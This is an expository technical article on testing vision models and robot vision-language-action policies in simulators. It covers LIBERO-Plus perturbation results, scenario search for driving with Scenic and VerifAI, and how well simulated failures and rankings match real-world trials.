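A model could classify every unseen combination correctly without meeting the requirement of identical probabilities, so "requires" in the title applies to this ideal and not to every model that succeeds. In pretrained models from the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families, additive contributions explained roughly 40 to 60% of the variation in the relevant features, compared with 12 to 42% for a random baseline. Models with more additive features were also more accurate on unseen combinations, though better training could account for both.

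## Testing systems that act in a simulator

An image classifier has no influence on the next picture it receives, but a robot's camera shows the results of the robot's own movements. Testing a robot or a self-driving car therefore requires a simulator that runs in a loop:

$$x_t=g(s_t,\theta),\qquad a_t=f(x_t,w),\qquad s_{t+1}=P(s_t,a_t)$$

At step *t*, the renderer *g* draws the current state *s_t* of the robot and the objects as an image *x_t*, with the scene factor *θ* at its chosen setting. The model *f* takes *x_t* and the instruction *w* and outputs a motor command *a_t*, and the physics engine *P* then computes the next state.

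Errors accumulate in this loop. If a model had a 1% chance of a fatal mistake at each step, it would complete 11% of attempts that last 220 steps. Robots can recover from many mistakes, but one mistake can make the next more likely, because the gripper is then in a position that never appeared in the training demonstrations. Lighting that slightly affects each image can therefore make the whole task fail, or make no difference if the robot corrects itself.

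The usual score, the share of attempts in which the robot completes the task, doesn't distinguish a robot that reaches for the wrong object from one that finds the right object and drops it. Chance also affects these scores more than it affects the scores of classifiers. Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, point out that repeated runs are not identical, so a single changed outcome is weak evidence.

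The simulator has to get the physics right as well as the appearance. If a simulated mug is too slippery, a good grasp will fail. Experimenters can also vary the physics. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven robot models under 22 separate changes, each at three strengths. Changing the mass and friction of objects by a factor of up to two reduced success to 70% of its normal level on average. Delaying the commands by one to five steps reduced it to 48%, although the images were as clear as before.

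### Robots that follow instructions

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and produces motor commands. It is usually a vision-language model that has been further trained to imitate recorded demonstrations. OpenVLA, which is widely used and has about seven billion parameters, divides each of the seven parts of a command into 256 levels and predicts them as if they were words. Other models, such as π0, generate a short sequence of continuous movements at once.

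The cameras are often fixed, so the robot may lose sight of something it needs. *Learning to See and Act* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot putting sugar in a cupboard. The front camera shows only the cupboard, and the two side cameras show only the sugar.

In *THE COLOSSEUM*, an early template for controlled tests of such systems, Pumacay, Krishna and colleagues (2024) trained models on 20 tasks in ordinary scenes and then changed one of 14 factors at a time, including object colour, lighting, camera position and friction. Success fell by 30 to 50% across these factors, and by at least 75% when they changed everything at once. Two models that used depth images to rebuild the scene in 3D performed well when the camera moved, while two that worked directly from flat images did not.

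### What LIBERO-Plus changes

Many tests of newer models use LIBERO, a simulated set of tasks for a robot arm. Its four main suites, called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long, have ten tasks each. By 2025, several models were completing more than 95% of them. *LIBERO-Plus*, which appeared in October 2025, tested ten models on the same tasks with seven kinds of change:

| Dimension | What changes | Where the change is made |
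|---|---|---|
| Camera | distance, position around the scene, or direction | environment code |
| Robot start | initial joint angles | environment code |
| Instruction | wording, rewritten by a language model | text input |
| Light | colour, direction, highlights and shadows | scene file |
| Background | textures of the surroundings and work surface | scene file |
| Noise | several kinds of blur, and fog | finished image |
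| Layout | extra objects, or a new position for the target | task file, for the extra objects |

LIBERO's scene files are plain-text XML. To make the light red, the program sets the light's colour values to "1 0 0", and another entry turns shadows on or off. The program changes the background by substituting one of 950 textures. The code that loads the scene sets the camera's new position. The program can move the camera up to twice as far away, shift it around the scene within cones of 15 to 75 degrees, or turn it on the spot by 2 to 10 degrees. None of these changes moves an object or alters the correct movements of the arm.

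### Success before and after

The table shows success rates in percent for seven of the models. The last row averages the fall over all ten.

| Model | Original | Camera | Robot start | Instruction | Light | Background | Noise | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 | 4.4 | 25.3 | 19.3 | 31.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 | 77.1 |
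| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 73.2 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 51.4 | 72.3 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 70.4 |
| π0-fast | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 63.3 | 73.0 | 67.7 | 75.8 | 70.3 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 59.1 | 80.0 | 25.3 | 34.3 |
| WorldVLA | 79.1 | 0.3 | 30.2 | 44.2 | 29.4 | 14.5 | 12.2 | 39.4 |
| Average fall (points) | | 62 | 60 | 25 | 30 | 23 | 40 | 30 |

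Changes to the camera and the robot's starting position reduced performance the most. As in other tests, this ranking depends on how widely each factor was varied. The researchers call the changes modest, but moving the camera up to twice as far away is hard to call modest.

The camera test is also easier than it looks for some models, because it moves only the external camera. OpenVLA-OFT has a second camera on the robot's wrist, and the version without the wrist camera did much worse when the external camera moved. With the external view replaced by a black image, three models still succeeded in 43 to 67% of attempts. With both views black, success rates were close to zero.

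The researchers also credit the wrist camera for the small effect of lighting on some models. The camera can't be the whole explanation, because OpenVLA-OFT without a wrist camera lost 27 points under changed light, while the original OpenVLA lost 72.

*LIBERO-Plus* contains 10,030 altered tasks. The researchers started with 14,000 and removed those that all or most models solved, so failure rates on the benchmark overstate how often such changes cause failures. The weak points were much the same a year later in *RoboSeed* (2026), which reports a model that reached 96.75% on LIBERO and 80.03% on *LIBERO-Plus* without further training. The model scored about 94 to 95% under changes of light and background, but 65.67% when the camera was moved and 60.77% when the robot started in a different pose.

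### Does the robot follow the instruction?

Rewording the instruction had the second-smallest average effect, which could mean either that the models understand language well or that they hardly use it. To tell which, the researchers gave OpenVLA-OFT no instruction. Its success on the Object suite barely changed, and they report a significant drop only on the Long suite.

They then changed the target object named in the instruction. For example, in a scene where the robot had learned to pick up alphabet soup, they told it to pick up the tomato sauce. The success rate fell almost to zero, and in nearly all the runs they examined, the robot fetched the original object. This is good evidence that the robot had learned a shortcut, relying on the familiar scene instead of the new instruction.

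The researchers' conclusion that the models tend to ignore instructions completely doesn't fit other results. With reworded instructions, OpenVLA-OFT scored 99.0% on the Object suite but only 53.2% on the Goal suite, where the tasks share the same objects and layout, so the picture alone can't show which task to do. The model seems to have learned to rely on the scene when the scene was enough to identify the task.

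Chen and colleagues found an even clearer effect of language. When they added one distracting clause to the instruction and left the original wording in place, OpenVLA-OFT's success fell to 0.5% of its normal level. This could not have happened if the model ignored its instructions, so it evidently processes the text, but it may not understand what the text asks for.

A model can also score high on LIBERO without reading the instructions. Jiang and colleagues trained a small network of about 90 million parameters that receives a task number instead of a sentence. It scored between 92.4% and 100% on the four suites, within one percentage point of the best published result on three of them.

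### Policies that memorise a layout

In robotics, a policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. A policy trained to reach for a bowl can succeed by learning where the bowl usually appears in the picture and which movement reaches it. Such a policy would still work with new wallpaper and extra objects, but fail when someone moves the bowl or the camera.

Five of the models, including π0 and UniVLA, performed about as well when extra objects were added but much worse when the target was moved. The models failed when both cameras went black, so they were not simply replaying a recorded movement.

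However, when the bowl is moved, the robot must both recognize it in a new place and make a new movement. It might recognize the bowl and still reach badly because no demonstration included that reach. To tell a recognition failure from a movement failure, an experimenter could check whether the gripper heads for the bowl's old position or its new one.

Jiang and colleagues also object that the changes in *LIBERO-Plus* fall outside the training conditions, so a drop may show weak generalisation rather than memorisation of the benchmark. They tested only conditions that the training data covered. On LIBERO, drawing new starting positions from the same generator changed success by less than one percentage point for three policies, so these policies had not memorised the exact test scenes. But on CALVIN, another simulated benchmark, they moved the blocks within the range used in training, and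 one policy's average fell from 4.17 to 3.14 tasks completed in a row, out of five. Memorisation therefore explains this drop better than it explains the failures with distant cameras.

*LIBERO-Plus* also fine-tuned a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 demonstrations in altered scenes, made by replaying old movements under new cameras, lights and backgrounds and keeping the successful runs. The success rate with a moved camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, at camera angles 5 degrees away from those in training. When the robot started in a new pose, which the training data did not include, the rate rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. Replaying works for changes in appearance because the correct movements stay the same, but it can't produce demonstrations for a bowl in a new place.

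### Two changes at once

To study combinations, the researchers tested OpenVLA-OFT 2,000 times under each of 15 pairs of changes. Their measure of interaction, which they call the compositionality gap, is negative exactly when

$$s_{AB}<\frac{s_A\,s_B}{s_0}$$

where *s_0* is the success rate without changes, *s_A* and *s_B* are the rates under each change, and *s_AB* is the rate under both. The right-hand side is the prediction for independent changes described earlier, corrected for the rate without changes. The table applies this formula to four of the pairs, with 97.1% for *s_0*.

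| Pair | Expected | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Background and camera | 50.6% | 37.7% |
| Robot start and noise | 28.8% | 22.2% |
| Camera and robot start | 23.1% | 19.1% |
| Layout and light | 60.7% | 57.2% |

Performance was worse than expected for all 15 pairs of changes, and the difference was statistically significant for 12. Testing only single changes would therefore have overestimated robustness. In the most striking case, changing the background lowered OpenVLA-OFT's score by about 11 points on its own, but by almost 20 when the camera had also been moved.

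The researchers' conclusion that generalisation is "intrinsically non-decomposable" goes too far, because whether an interaction is negative depends partly on the scale used to measure the losses. If the losses in percentage points added up, moving both the camera and the robot's starting position would have left no successes, but 19% remained.

### The reply: a problem of spatial modelling

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think*, offer a more hopeful explanation of the camera failures. They distinguish spatial modelling, done by the image encoder, from physical modelling, done by the parts that combine the encoder's output with the instruction and choose movements. They argue that a new camera angle distorts the image features but leaves physical modelling intact.

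If so, a small correction to the features should restore performance. Their simplest method rescales and shifts them:

$$\hat F=(1+\gamma)\odot F+\beta$$

Here *F* contains the image's features, and *γ* and *β* are lists of 2,048 numbers each that stay the same for every image. A second method makes small changes to the layers inside the image encoder. The researchers applied both methods to π0.5, the successor of π0, and compared them with LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, applied more broadly to the model.

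| Adaptation | Numbers trained | Success with new cameras |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 48.5% |
| Rescaling and shifting | about 4,000 | 87.1% |
| Small changes inside the image encoder | 4.7 million | 90.8% |
| LoRA | 467 million | 90.3% |

The second row is the best evidence for their view. Four thousand numbers are far too few to teach a robot 40 tasks, so the skills must already have been in the model.

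This does not prove that the fault lies only in the image encoder, because the comparison lacks an equally small correction to the part that chooses movements, which might have worked as well. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) changed how a model expresses its movements and found the largest gains when the camera or the robot's starting state changed. Li and colleagues also left the wrist camera on, so the adapted model might have learned to rely more on that unchanged view.

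Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies*, removed that possibility by masking the wrist camera. With it masked, π0.5 fine-tuned with the ordinary camera succeeded in only 16.8% of the *LIBERO-Plus* camera tests. Training on pairs of views of the same moment raised this to 79.8%, and penalising the model for choosing different movements in the two views raised it to 87.2%. An exploratory attempt to supply features that stay stable across views reached only 15.3%. But the successful method may also have changed the image encoder, so its success doesn't show where the original fault was.

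The reply's result is also narrower than its title suggests, because the adaptation needs one demonstration of each task from the new camera position. The original test measured whether a robot can cope when someone moves its camera without warning, whereas the 87.1% was measured after adaptation. Adaptation is useful for anyone installing a robot in a new room, but less so if someone bumps the camera during work. Li and colleagues also tested changes in light, background and noise, where π0.5 already scored at least 93.5% without adaptation. They did not run the tests that change the robot's starting state, the layout or the instructions, so the evidence that policies memorise layouts still stands.

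### Describing and searching driving scenes

A driving test has to position objects sensibly relative to one another. If the experimenter chose every car's position and direction independently, many cars would end up on the pavement or inside one another. Scenic, a programming language that Fremont, Dreossi and colleagues introduced in 2019, solves this by letting the experimenter describe a distribution of scenes. A short program might park a car beside a visible stretch of kerb, at an angle of 10 to 20 degrees to the road, and choose its colour and the weather at random.

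The program can also state requirements, for example that one car must be able to see another. If *p(θ)* is the distribution before the requirements and *C* is the set of scenes that meet them, Scenic samples from

$$p(\theta\mid C)=\frac{p(\theta)\,\mathbf 1[\theta\in C]}{\Pr(C)}$$

The simplest method draws a random scene, discards it if it breaks a requirement, and tries again. A simulator then renders the scenes that remain. Later versions of the language also describe behaviour over time, such as a car ahead that brakes suddenly. The failure rate over random samples is informative about real roads only if the program's scenes resemble those found on them.

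VerifAI, a toolkit from largely the same group, can search such a distribution for failures. The user states what the car must do, and the toolkit turns each simulated drive into a number that is negative if the car broke the rule. For a rule that the car must always stay at least *d_min* from an obstacle, the number is

$$\rho=\min_t\,(d_t-d_{\min})$$

where *d_t* is the distance at time *t*. Like the decision margin, it shows how close a successful drive came to failing. The toolkit can sample at random, or use methods such as Bayesian optimisation that choose the next scene from earlier results.

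In *VerifAI* (2019), Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues tested a simulated car that used a neural network to detect traffic cones and had to steer around a broken-down vehicle behind them. Their search of simulated scenes found one in which the broken-down vehicle was orange, the network misclassified the cones in front of it, and the car crashed. Because such a search can change several factors between drives, the natural follow-up is a controlled test that reruns the same scene with only the vehicle's color changed.

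## Telling a real weakness from a reaction to rendered images

Suppose a classifier recognises a rendered mug in profile but not from above. It may rely on a shortcut, such as visible coffee, and fail because the mug is empty. The view may instead hide too much of the mug for anyone to recognise it. The mesh may also be poor, with an inside unlike a real mug's. Or the failure may come from rendering shift, for example if the light is too even or the glaze too clean.

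A mistake caused by a shortcut or a hidden part would probably also occur on a photograph of a real mug from the same angle, while one caused by a poor mesh or the difference between rendered and real images probably would not. Photographs are therefore the most direct test, but they take the most work, so it makes sense to try easier checks first.

### Checks that need no photographs

The easiest check is whether the model recognises the object in the reference condition, which the conserved-prediction rate already requires. A search like the one for MAPS can also catch meshes that no setting makes recognisable. Even if a mesh passes both checks, changing a scene factor can make the rendering less realistic. Suppose a mesh of a chrome kettle has a plain grey material. It looks acceptable from the front under soft light. From the side, where a real kettle would reflect a window, the grey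 surface looks wrong, and the model may fail for that reason alone.

The experimenter can also repeat a change at several levels of realism, for example with a rasteriser and a path tracer, or with simple and carefully tuned materials. If the drop in accuracy shrinks as the images improve, some of it was probably due to rendering. A drop that stays the same is better evidence of a weakness in the model, although every version could share a fault, such as surfaces without scratches or dust. Repeating the test with a second mesh of the same category helps check whether the first mesh caused the drop.

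More realistic rendering does not always bring simulated results closer to real ones. In *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) built SIMPLER, a simulator for testing robot policies trained on real demonstrations. They placed a photograph of the real room behind the simulated objects, copied the texture of the real drawers onto the simulated ones, and matched the colours of the robot arm. The table shows how much three policies' success rates at opening and closing drawers differed between simulation and reality.

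| What matched the real scene | Average difference in success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 27.2 points |
| Drawers and arm | 32.8 points |
| Background | 19.8 points |
| Background and drawers | 25.3 points |
| Background, drawers and arm | 13.6 points |

Matching the drawers and arm but not the background worsened the agreement. Li and colleagues suspect that the policies react badly when parts of a scene look inconsistent. An experimenter who compared only two levels of realism could therefore draw the wrong conclusion.

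Fine-tuning on rendered images takes more effort, but it makes the model familiar with the look of the renderer, so any part of the drop caused by unfamiliarity should disappear. Ruiz and colleagues fine-tuned their ConvNeXt and Swin networks on the NVD objects for 30 passes through the training images, which showed each object in the reference pose under bright light. When they repeated the rotation test, the networks still lost many correct predictions, and ConvNeXt still did better than Swin. Unfamiliarity with rendered images was therefore probably not the main cause of either result.

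This control is weak because all the fine-tuning images showed the same side of each object. The networks may have learned to rely on that side, which would itself cause a drop. Some of the smaller ConvNeXt networks did collapse when the object faced backwards, and Ruiz and colleagues suggest that these networks had overfitted to the reference pose. A fairer control would use other rendered objects, in the same mix of poses as the original training photographs. The group repeated only the rotation test, so its results for size, camera height and occlusion have no fine-tuning control.

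Too much fine-tuning can also distort the results. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared five vision-language-action models on nine tabletop tasks, both in simulation and on a real robot. In *REALM* (2025), one of its three simulators, the simulated results were closest to the real ones after fine-tuning on ten demonstrations per task. With 20 demonstrations, the relative harm done by different kinds of change matched reality less well than with no fine-tuning. The researchers could find the best amount only by comparing with real trials, so someone without such trials would not know how much fine-tuning to use.

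### Matched photographs and the difference of differences

For the most direct check, the experimenter photographs real scenes that match the rendered ones, both in the reference condition and after the change. The result is a difference of differences, the drop on photographs minus the drop on renderings:

$$D=\bigl[a_P(\tilde\theta)-a_P(\theta)\bigr]-\bigl[a_R(\tilde\theta)-a_R(\theta)\bigr]$$

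Here *a_P* is the accuracy on photographs, *a_R* is the accuracy on renderings, *θ̃* is the reference condition, and *θ* is the changed setting. The numbers below are invented.

| | In profile | From above | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 90% | 70% | 20 points |
| Renderings | 75% | 45% | 30 points |

In this example *D* is −10 points. The model has a real weakness, because it also loses 20 points on photographs, but the renderings make it look larger than it is. A positive *D* would mean that they made it look smaller. The 15-point gap in the reference condition is rendering shift. It lowers both rendered accuracies equally, so it does not affect *D*, which measures only the interaction between the rendering and the change of view.

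*D* can be zero even when both drops are large, so a value of zero does not mean that the model is robust. Like the accuracy gap described earlier, *D* can be misleading when a model starts with very low accuracy, as ResNet-18 did on the 3DB mug. The decision margin avoids this second problem.

Measuring small differences takes many images. With 50 independent images in each of the four cells and accuracies near 70%, the standard error of *D* is about 13 points, which is larger than the effect in the example. Estimating *D* to within 5 points with 95% confidence would take about 1,300 images per cell, though using the same objects and poses in every cell can reduce that number.

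Li and colleagues made this kind of comparison for robots by changing the background, lighting, table texture, camera position and number of distracting objects, both in SIMPLER and in a real room. New patterned table textures lowered the success rate by 25 points on the real robot and 24 in simulation, and new plain colours lowered it by 4 and 2 points, so *D* was only 1 or 2 points. Camera position and table texture mattered much more than lighting and distractors in both settings. This is good evidence that simulation can identify the factors that matter, although both policies were versions of the same model, RT-1.

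### The physical check in 3DB

To test whether the failures they found with 3DB also occur in a real room, Leclerc and colleagues designed a studio and built a digital copy of it, using reference pictures for the shapes and materials and a panoramic photograph for the lighting. They then placed digital copies of real objects in the virtual studio and varied the objects' positions and orientations.

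For each object, the group chose five renderings that ResNet-18 classified correctly and five that it got wrong. They recreated each scene in the real studio and photographed it with a handheld iPhone. To line up the shot, they wrote an app that laid a transparent copy of the rendering, or just its edges, over the camera's view.

The classifier was right on both the photograph and the rendering, or wrong on both, in 85% of cases. Because it was right on half of the renderings, unrelated results would have agreed 50% of the time. On the error consistency scale described earlier, the agreement is 0.7. Choosing five correctly classified and five misclassified renderings of each object kept the results from agreeing simply because some objects are easier than others.

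Agreement was better for objects with simple, non-metallic materials, such as the bowl, mug and sandal, than for metallic ones, such as the hammer and drill. Leclerc and colleagues suggest that tuning the materials more carefully might help. Yet the classifier had recognised far fewer of the plain renderings of the bowl and mug than of the hammer and drill, so a good score in the reference condition did not guarantee that an object's results would carry over. However, each object had only ten photographs, so a single photograph changes the agreement by 10 points.

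### What 85% agreement would mean in use

The equal numbers of right and wrong renderings make it easy to misread the 85%. In most tests, the model gets far more scenes right than wrong. Let *q* be the share of simulated scenes on which it fails. Let *v₋* be the share of those failures that also occur in reality, and *v₊* the share of simulated successes that are also successes in reality. Then

$$\text{real failure rate}=q\,v_-+(1-q)(1-v_+)$$

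$$\text{share of real failures predicted}=\frac{q\,v_-}{q\,v_-+(1-q)(1-v_+)}$$

The table assumes that *v₋* and *v₊* are both 85% and stay the same whatever the mix of scenes.

| Simulated scenes that fail | Real scenes that fail | Real failures that the simulation predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 85% |
| 10% | 22% | 39% |
| 2% | 16% | 10% |

In the middle row, 10 of 100 scenes fail in simulation, and 8.5 of those also fail in reality. The other 90 pass in simulation, but 15% of them, or 13.5, fail in reality. The simulation misses 13.5 of the 22 real failures, even though its predictions of both passes and failures are right 85% of the time. An experimenter who photographs only the simulated failures would not find the missed ones.

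The result also depends on the individual values of *v₊* and *v₋*. The 85% overall agreement is their average, since the numbers of right and wrong renderings were equal. If *v₊* is 95% and *v₋* is 75%, then 12% of the real scenes in the middle row fail and the simulation predicts 63% of those failures. If the two values are swapped, 32% fail and the simulation predicts 30% of them.

The photographs show that many individual errors also occur with real objects, but Leclerc and colleagues did not use them to test most of the conclusions they drew from their simulations. They varied only the objects' positions and orientations in one room. They did not photograph the mug in any of the 408 panorama settings, wrap real objects in animal skins or fill a real mug with different liquids. They also did not report a difference of differences for any factor. The claim that cluttered backgrounds make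 mugs harder to recognise therefore rests on renderings, although the experiments with pasted photographs described earlier make an effect of background plausible.

### Real objects with unusual surfaces

A model's reaction to rendered surfaces can itself be a real weakness. In SIMPLER, a policy called Octo-Base never succeeded when the simulated robot arm had its original colours, but it succeeded in 29.3% of attempts with one of the recoloured arms. When Li and colleagues wrapped the real arm in various gift papers, Octo-Base was again more sensitive to the change than another policy, RT-1-X. Octo-Base therefore depends on the arm's appearance in real images as well as rendered ones, which could matter to anyone who repaints or covers a robot.

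3D-printed objects raise the same issue without any renderer. They cast real shadows and are photographed with a camera, but their plain plastic surfaces look like those of a simple mesh. In *Fake or Real, Can Robots Tell?*, Tavella, Drinkwater and Cangelosi (2025) photographed ten real tools and ten printed objects from above with a camera on a robot arm. Software cut each object out of its photo, and eight open vision-language models described it in a few words.

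The main score was CIDEr, which measures how closely a model's wording matches a description written by a person. All eight models scored lower on the printed objects. Qwen 2.5 VL fell from 1.43 to 0.60, and BLIP2 from 0.94 to 0.13. Some errors were severe, with Mistral 3.1 describing a black wing nut as a chocolate with a light brown filling and LLaVA 1.6 describing a black bolt as a firearm.

Tavella and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on surface appearance. The errors are consistent with that, but the experiment did not isolate the effect of surface appearance. They present the printed objects as counterparts of the real ones, but only the adjustable wrench, hammer and screwdriver appear in both sets. The real set also includes pliers, tweezers and a multimeter, while more than half of the printed set consists of nuts and bolts. A loose nut seen from above may be harder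 to name than a pair of pliers, whatever its surface.

The scores also varied greatly between objects. Based on the published standard deviations, the drop for Qwen 2.5 VL is only about 1.3 standard errors, so chance could explain it. The drop for BLIP2 is more convincing, at about three standard errors. A better test would be to print a copy of each real tool and photograph both in the same pose. Painting the copy to look like metal would then show how much of the drop came from the surface.

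The result also depended on the choice of score. CLIPScore, which uses CLIP to measure how well a caption fits an image, hardly differed between the two sets of objects. ROUGE, which counts shared words, was slightly higher on the printed objects for four of the eight models. A tester who used only one of these scores could have concluded that the objects' material made no difference.

### From a simulated road to a test track

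A driving test can compare a whole system's behaviour in simulation and in reality. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) used a track in California and a digital copy of it. In their scenario, a car turns right while a pedestrian crosses the road, stops for a moment and walks on. They varied when the pedestrian set off, the distance walked before stopping, and the length of the pause. They counted a run as unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of each other.

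Scenic and VerifAI, the tools described earlier, generated 1,294 simulated cases, of which 2% were unsafe. The group chose seven to run on the track: two unsafe cases (F), three safe cases with settings close to those of unsafe ones (M), and two safe cases surrounded by other safe ones (S). A pulley moved a dummy pedestrian, and the car ran Apollo, an open-source driving system.

| Case | Smallest distance in simulation | Smallest distances on the track | Unsafe track runs |
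|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 2.23 m | 2.06 to 6.19 m | 2 of 4 |
| F2 | 1.91 m | 1.58 to 3.24 m | 3 of 4 |
| M1 | 4.05 m | 7.20 to 7.89 m | 0 of 2 |
| M2 | 4.78 m | 3.40 to 14.38 m | 0 of 5 |
| M3 | 5.85 m | 1.94 to 6.36 m | 1 of 3 |
| S1 | 5.45 m | 2.79 to 8.50 m | 0 of 3 |
| S2 | 5.95 m | 6.36 to 9.00 m | 0 of 2 |

Of the eight runs that the simulation predicted to be unsafe, five (62.5%) were unsafe on the track, and in one of these the car hit the dummy. Of the 15 runs predicted to be safe, 14 (93.3%) were safe. The simulation was therefore useful for choosing what to test, since random cases would rarely have been unsafe even in simulation. Choosing track tests carefully matters because eight people needed half a day to set up the equipment and another half day to complete about 25 runs.

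Whether similar settings failed was a more reliable guide to safety than the simulated distance. M3 had a larger simulated distance than S1, but it was the only supposedly safe case with an unsafe run. Its settings were close to those of failing cases, so small timing errors could make it fail. Testing the settings around a simulated success is therefore worthwhile even when the simulated distance is large.

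The formula used for 3DB gives a real failure rate of about 8% here and implies that the simulation predicts only about 16% of the failures. That is probably too pessimistic, because two thirds of the supposedly safe runs came from the M cases. None of the five runs of S1 and S2 was unsafe, but five runs are too few to rule out even a high failure rate.

Fremont and colleagues also recreated four of the track runs in simulation, using the timing recorded on the track, and simulated each one five times. They mainly measured the largest mismatch between two paths in position or time, in metres or seconds. It averaged 5 to 11 between track and simulation but only 1 to 4 among the repeated simulations, so the simulation's random variation alone does not explain the gap. They list possible causes including GPS errors, a manually triggered pedestrian, simplified physics, different computers and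 differences in what the sensors detected.

The experiment provides little evidence about rendered camera images, because Apollo detected obstacles with LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses. The researchers traced only one of the six unsafe runs, the one with the collision, to a failure to detect the pedestrian. They attributed four of the others to planning and one to a wrong prediction of the pedestrian's path.

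### Can a simulation rank models correctly?

Someone who only wants to choose between models may not need accurate simulated success rates. If every model does 20 points worse in simulation than in reality, the ranking is still correct. Researchers often use Spearman's correlation to measure how well the rankings agree. It is 1 for identical orders, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones.

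This measure treats all exchanges of neighbouring models alike. Suppose policies A, B and C succeed in 80%, 50% and 45% of real attempts. A simulation that exchanges B and C has made a harmless mistake, while one that exchanges A and B would lead to a much worse choice, but the correlation is 0.5 in both cases. Li and colleagues therefore introduced the mean maximum rank violation:

$$\text{MMRV}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_j\Bigl(|R_i-R_j|\;\mathbf 1\bigl[(S_i<S_j)\neq(R_i<R_j)\bigr]\Bigr)$$

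*R_i* is the real success rate of policy *i*, and *S_i* is its simulated success rate. For each policy, the formula takes the largest real difference in success between it and any policy wrongly ordered relative to it, then averages these differences over all policies. A lower score is better. Exchanging B and C gives 0.03, and exchanging A and B gives 0.20.

The original SIMPLER study is the best-known evidence in favour of trusting simulated rankings. Across three groups of tasks, the average violation was 0.056, and the ordinary correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.924. The results also held up reasonably well when the researchers changed objects' friction and mass within plausible limits, or replaced the physics engine. The choice of object may also matter little for the ranking. In the 2026 comparison, researchers replaced a banana in REALM with five other foods,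 briefly retraining the policies each time, and success rates changed but the order of the policies did not.

But the six policies in the main SIMPLER comparison were easy to rank. Three were checkpoints of the same model, including one from the very beginning of training that almost any reasonable simulator would rank near the bottom. Ranking policies of similar quality is a harder test, and the one that matters for choosing between good models.

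The 2026 comparison is closer to that situation, because it tested five recent models, three from the π0 family and two from Nvidia's GR00T family. The table gives the Spearman correlations with the real rankings. The visual changes include blur, contrast and lighting.

| Simulator | Visual changes | Layout | Instructions | New objects | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REALM | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
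| VLA-Arena | 0.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| SIMPLER | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.20 | not tested | 0.40 |

VLA-Arena ranked the models perfectly when the instructions changed but no better than chance when the images changed, so a simulator validated for one kind of change may be useless for another. The simulators also differed in which changes harmed performance most. On the real robot, new objects did the most harm and visual changes the least, and REALM reproduced both results. In VLA-Arena, layout changes did the most harm, and in SIMPLER, visual changes did more harm than new instructions.

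These figures are too uncertain to rank the simulators. With five models, 12% of random orderings would reach a correlation of 0.7 or more. The real rankings are also uncertain because they are based on only about 45 attempts per model, so the difference between two models has a standard error of around 10 points. REALM may also have had an advantage, since its design follows DROID, the robot set-up used in the real trials. Li and colleagues had matched SIMPLER to two other robots.

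*H2RBench* (2026) compares only four methods per task, so it pools the tasks and calculates one correlation over all 16 pairs of method and task. The pooled correlation is steadier, but if some tasks are easy both in simulation and in reality, it will be high even when the simulation ranks the four methods at random within each task. *H2RBench* also reports the mean maximum rank violation for individual tasks, which avoids this problem.

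A more basic objection is that models differ in how strongly they react to rendering. *AutoEval* (2025), which describes a system that runs real robot trials with very little human help, found that the SIMPLER simulator matched reality well on some tasks, such as opening a drawer. But when the task was to put an aubergine in a sink, the policy Open-π0 did very poorly in SIMPLER and well in reality, so anyone relying on the simulation would have rejected a good policy. Averaging over more simulated attempts cannot correct an error that affects one model and not the others.

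The objection applies equally to image classifiers, because the conserved-prediction rate corrects for only part of the shift from photographs to rendered images. Ruiz and colleagues did not check their ranking of ConvNeXt and Swin against matched photographs.

Simulated rankings are more reliable for making a shortlist than for choosing a winner. In the 2026 comparison, the best model on the real robot ranked in the top two in REALM for all four kinds of change, and in SIMPLER for all three it covered. VLA-Arena also ranked it in the top two for three of the four kinds, but for visual changes it placed the real winner, GR00T N1.7, fourth out of five. This is only modest support for shortlisting by simulation, because the comparison covered so few models and π0.5 won three of the four real comparisons. Testers can guard against a mistake like VLA-Arena's by including one or two low-ranked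 models in the real trials.

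## Do larger models and web-scale training close the gaps

Many of the failures described so far come from models that are small or old by the standards of late 2026. Larger models trained on more images usually do better, but it is hard to say why, because developers tend to change the model's size, the number and variety of training images, and the training objective together. The objective for an ordinary classifier is to choose from a fixed list of categories, for CLIP it is to match images to captions, and for DINOv2 it is to give similar features to different versions of the same picture. Finding out which change helped requires models that differ in only one respect, and developers publish few of these.

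### Size and data in NVD

The ten networks that Ruiz and colleagues tested on NVD come fairly close. They include several sizes of ConvNeXt and Swin, some trained only on the usual ImageNet and some pretrained on ImageNet-22k, the full collection of about 14 million photographs. The table shows the percentage of all NVD images that each network classified correctly.

| Size | Pretraining | ConvNeXt | Swin | ConvNeXt, top five | Swin, top five |
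|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny, 28 million parameters | none | 24.7 | 21.1 | 46.7 | 41.1 |
| Small, 50 million | none | 27.7 | 22.1 | 50.0 | 42.9 |
| Base, 89 million | none | 23.5 | 22.7 | 50.2 | 45.2 |
| Base, 89 million | ImageNet-22k | 34.0 | 31.5 | 58.9 | 56.6 |
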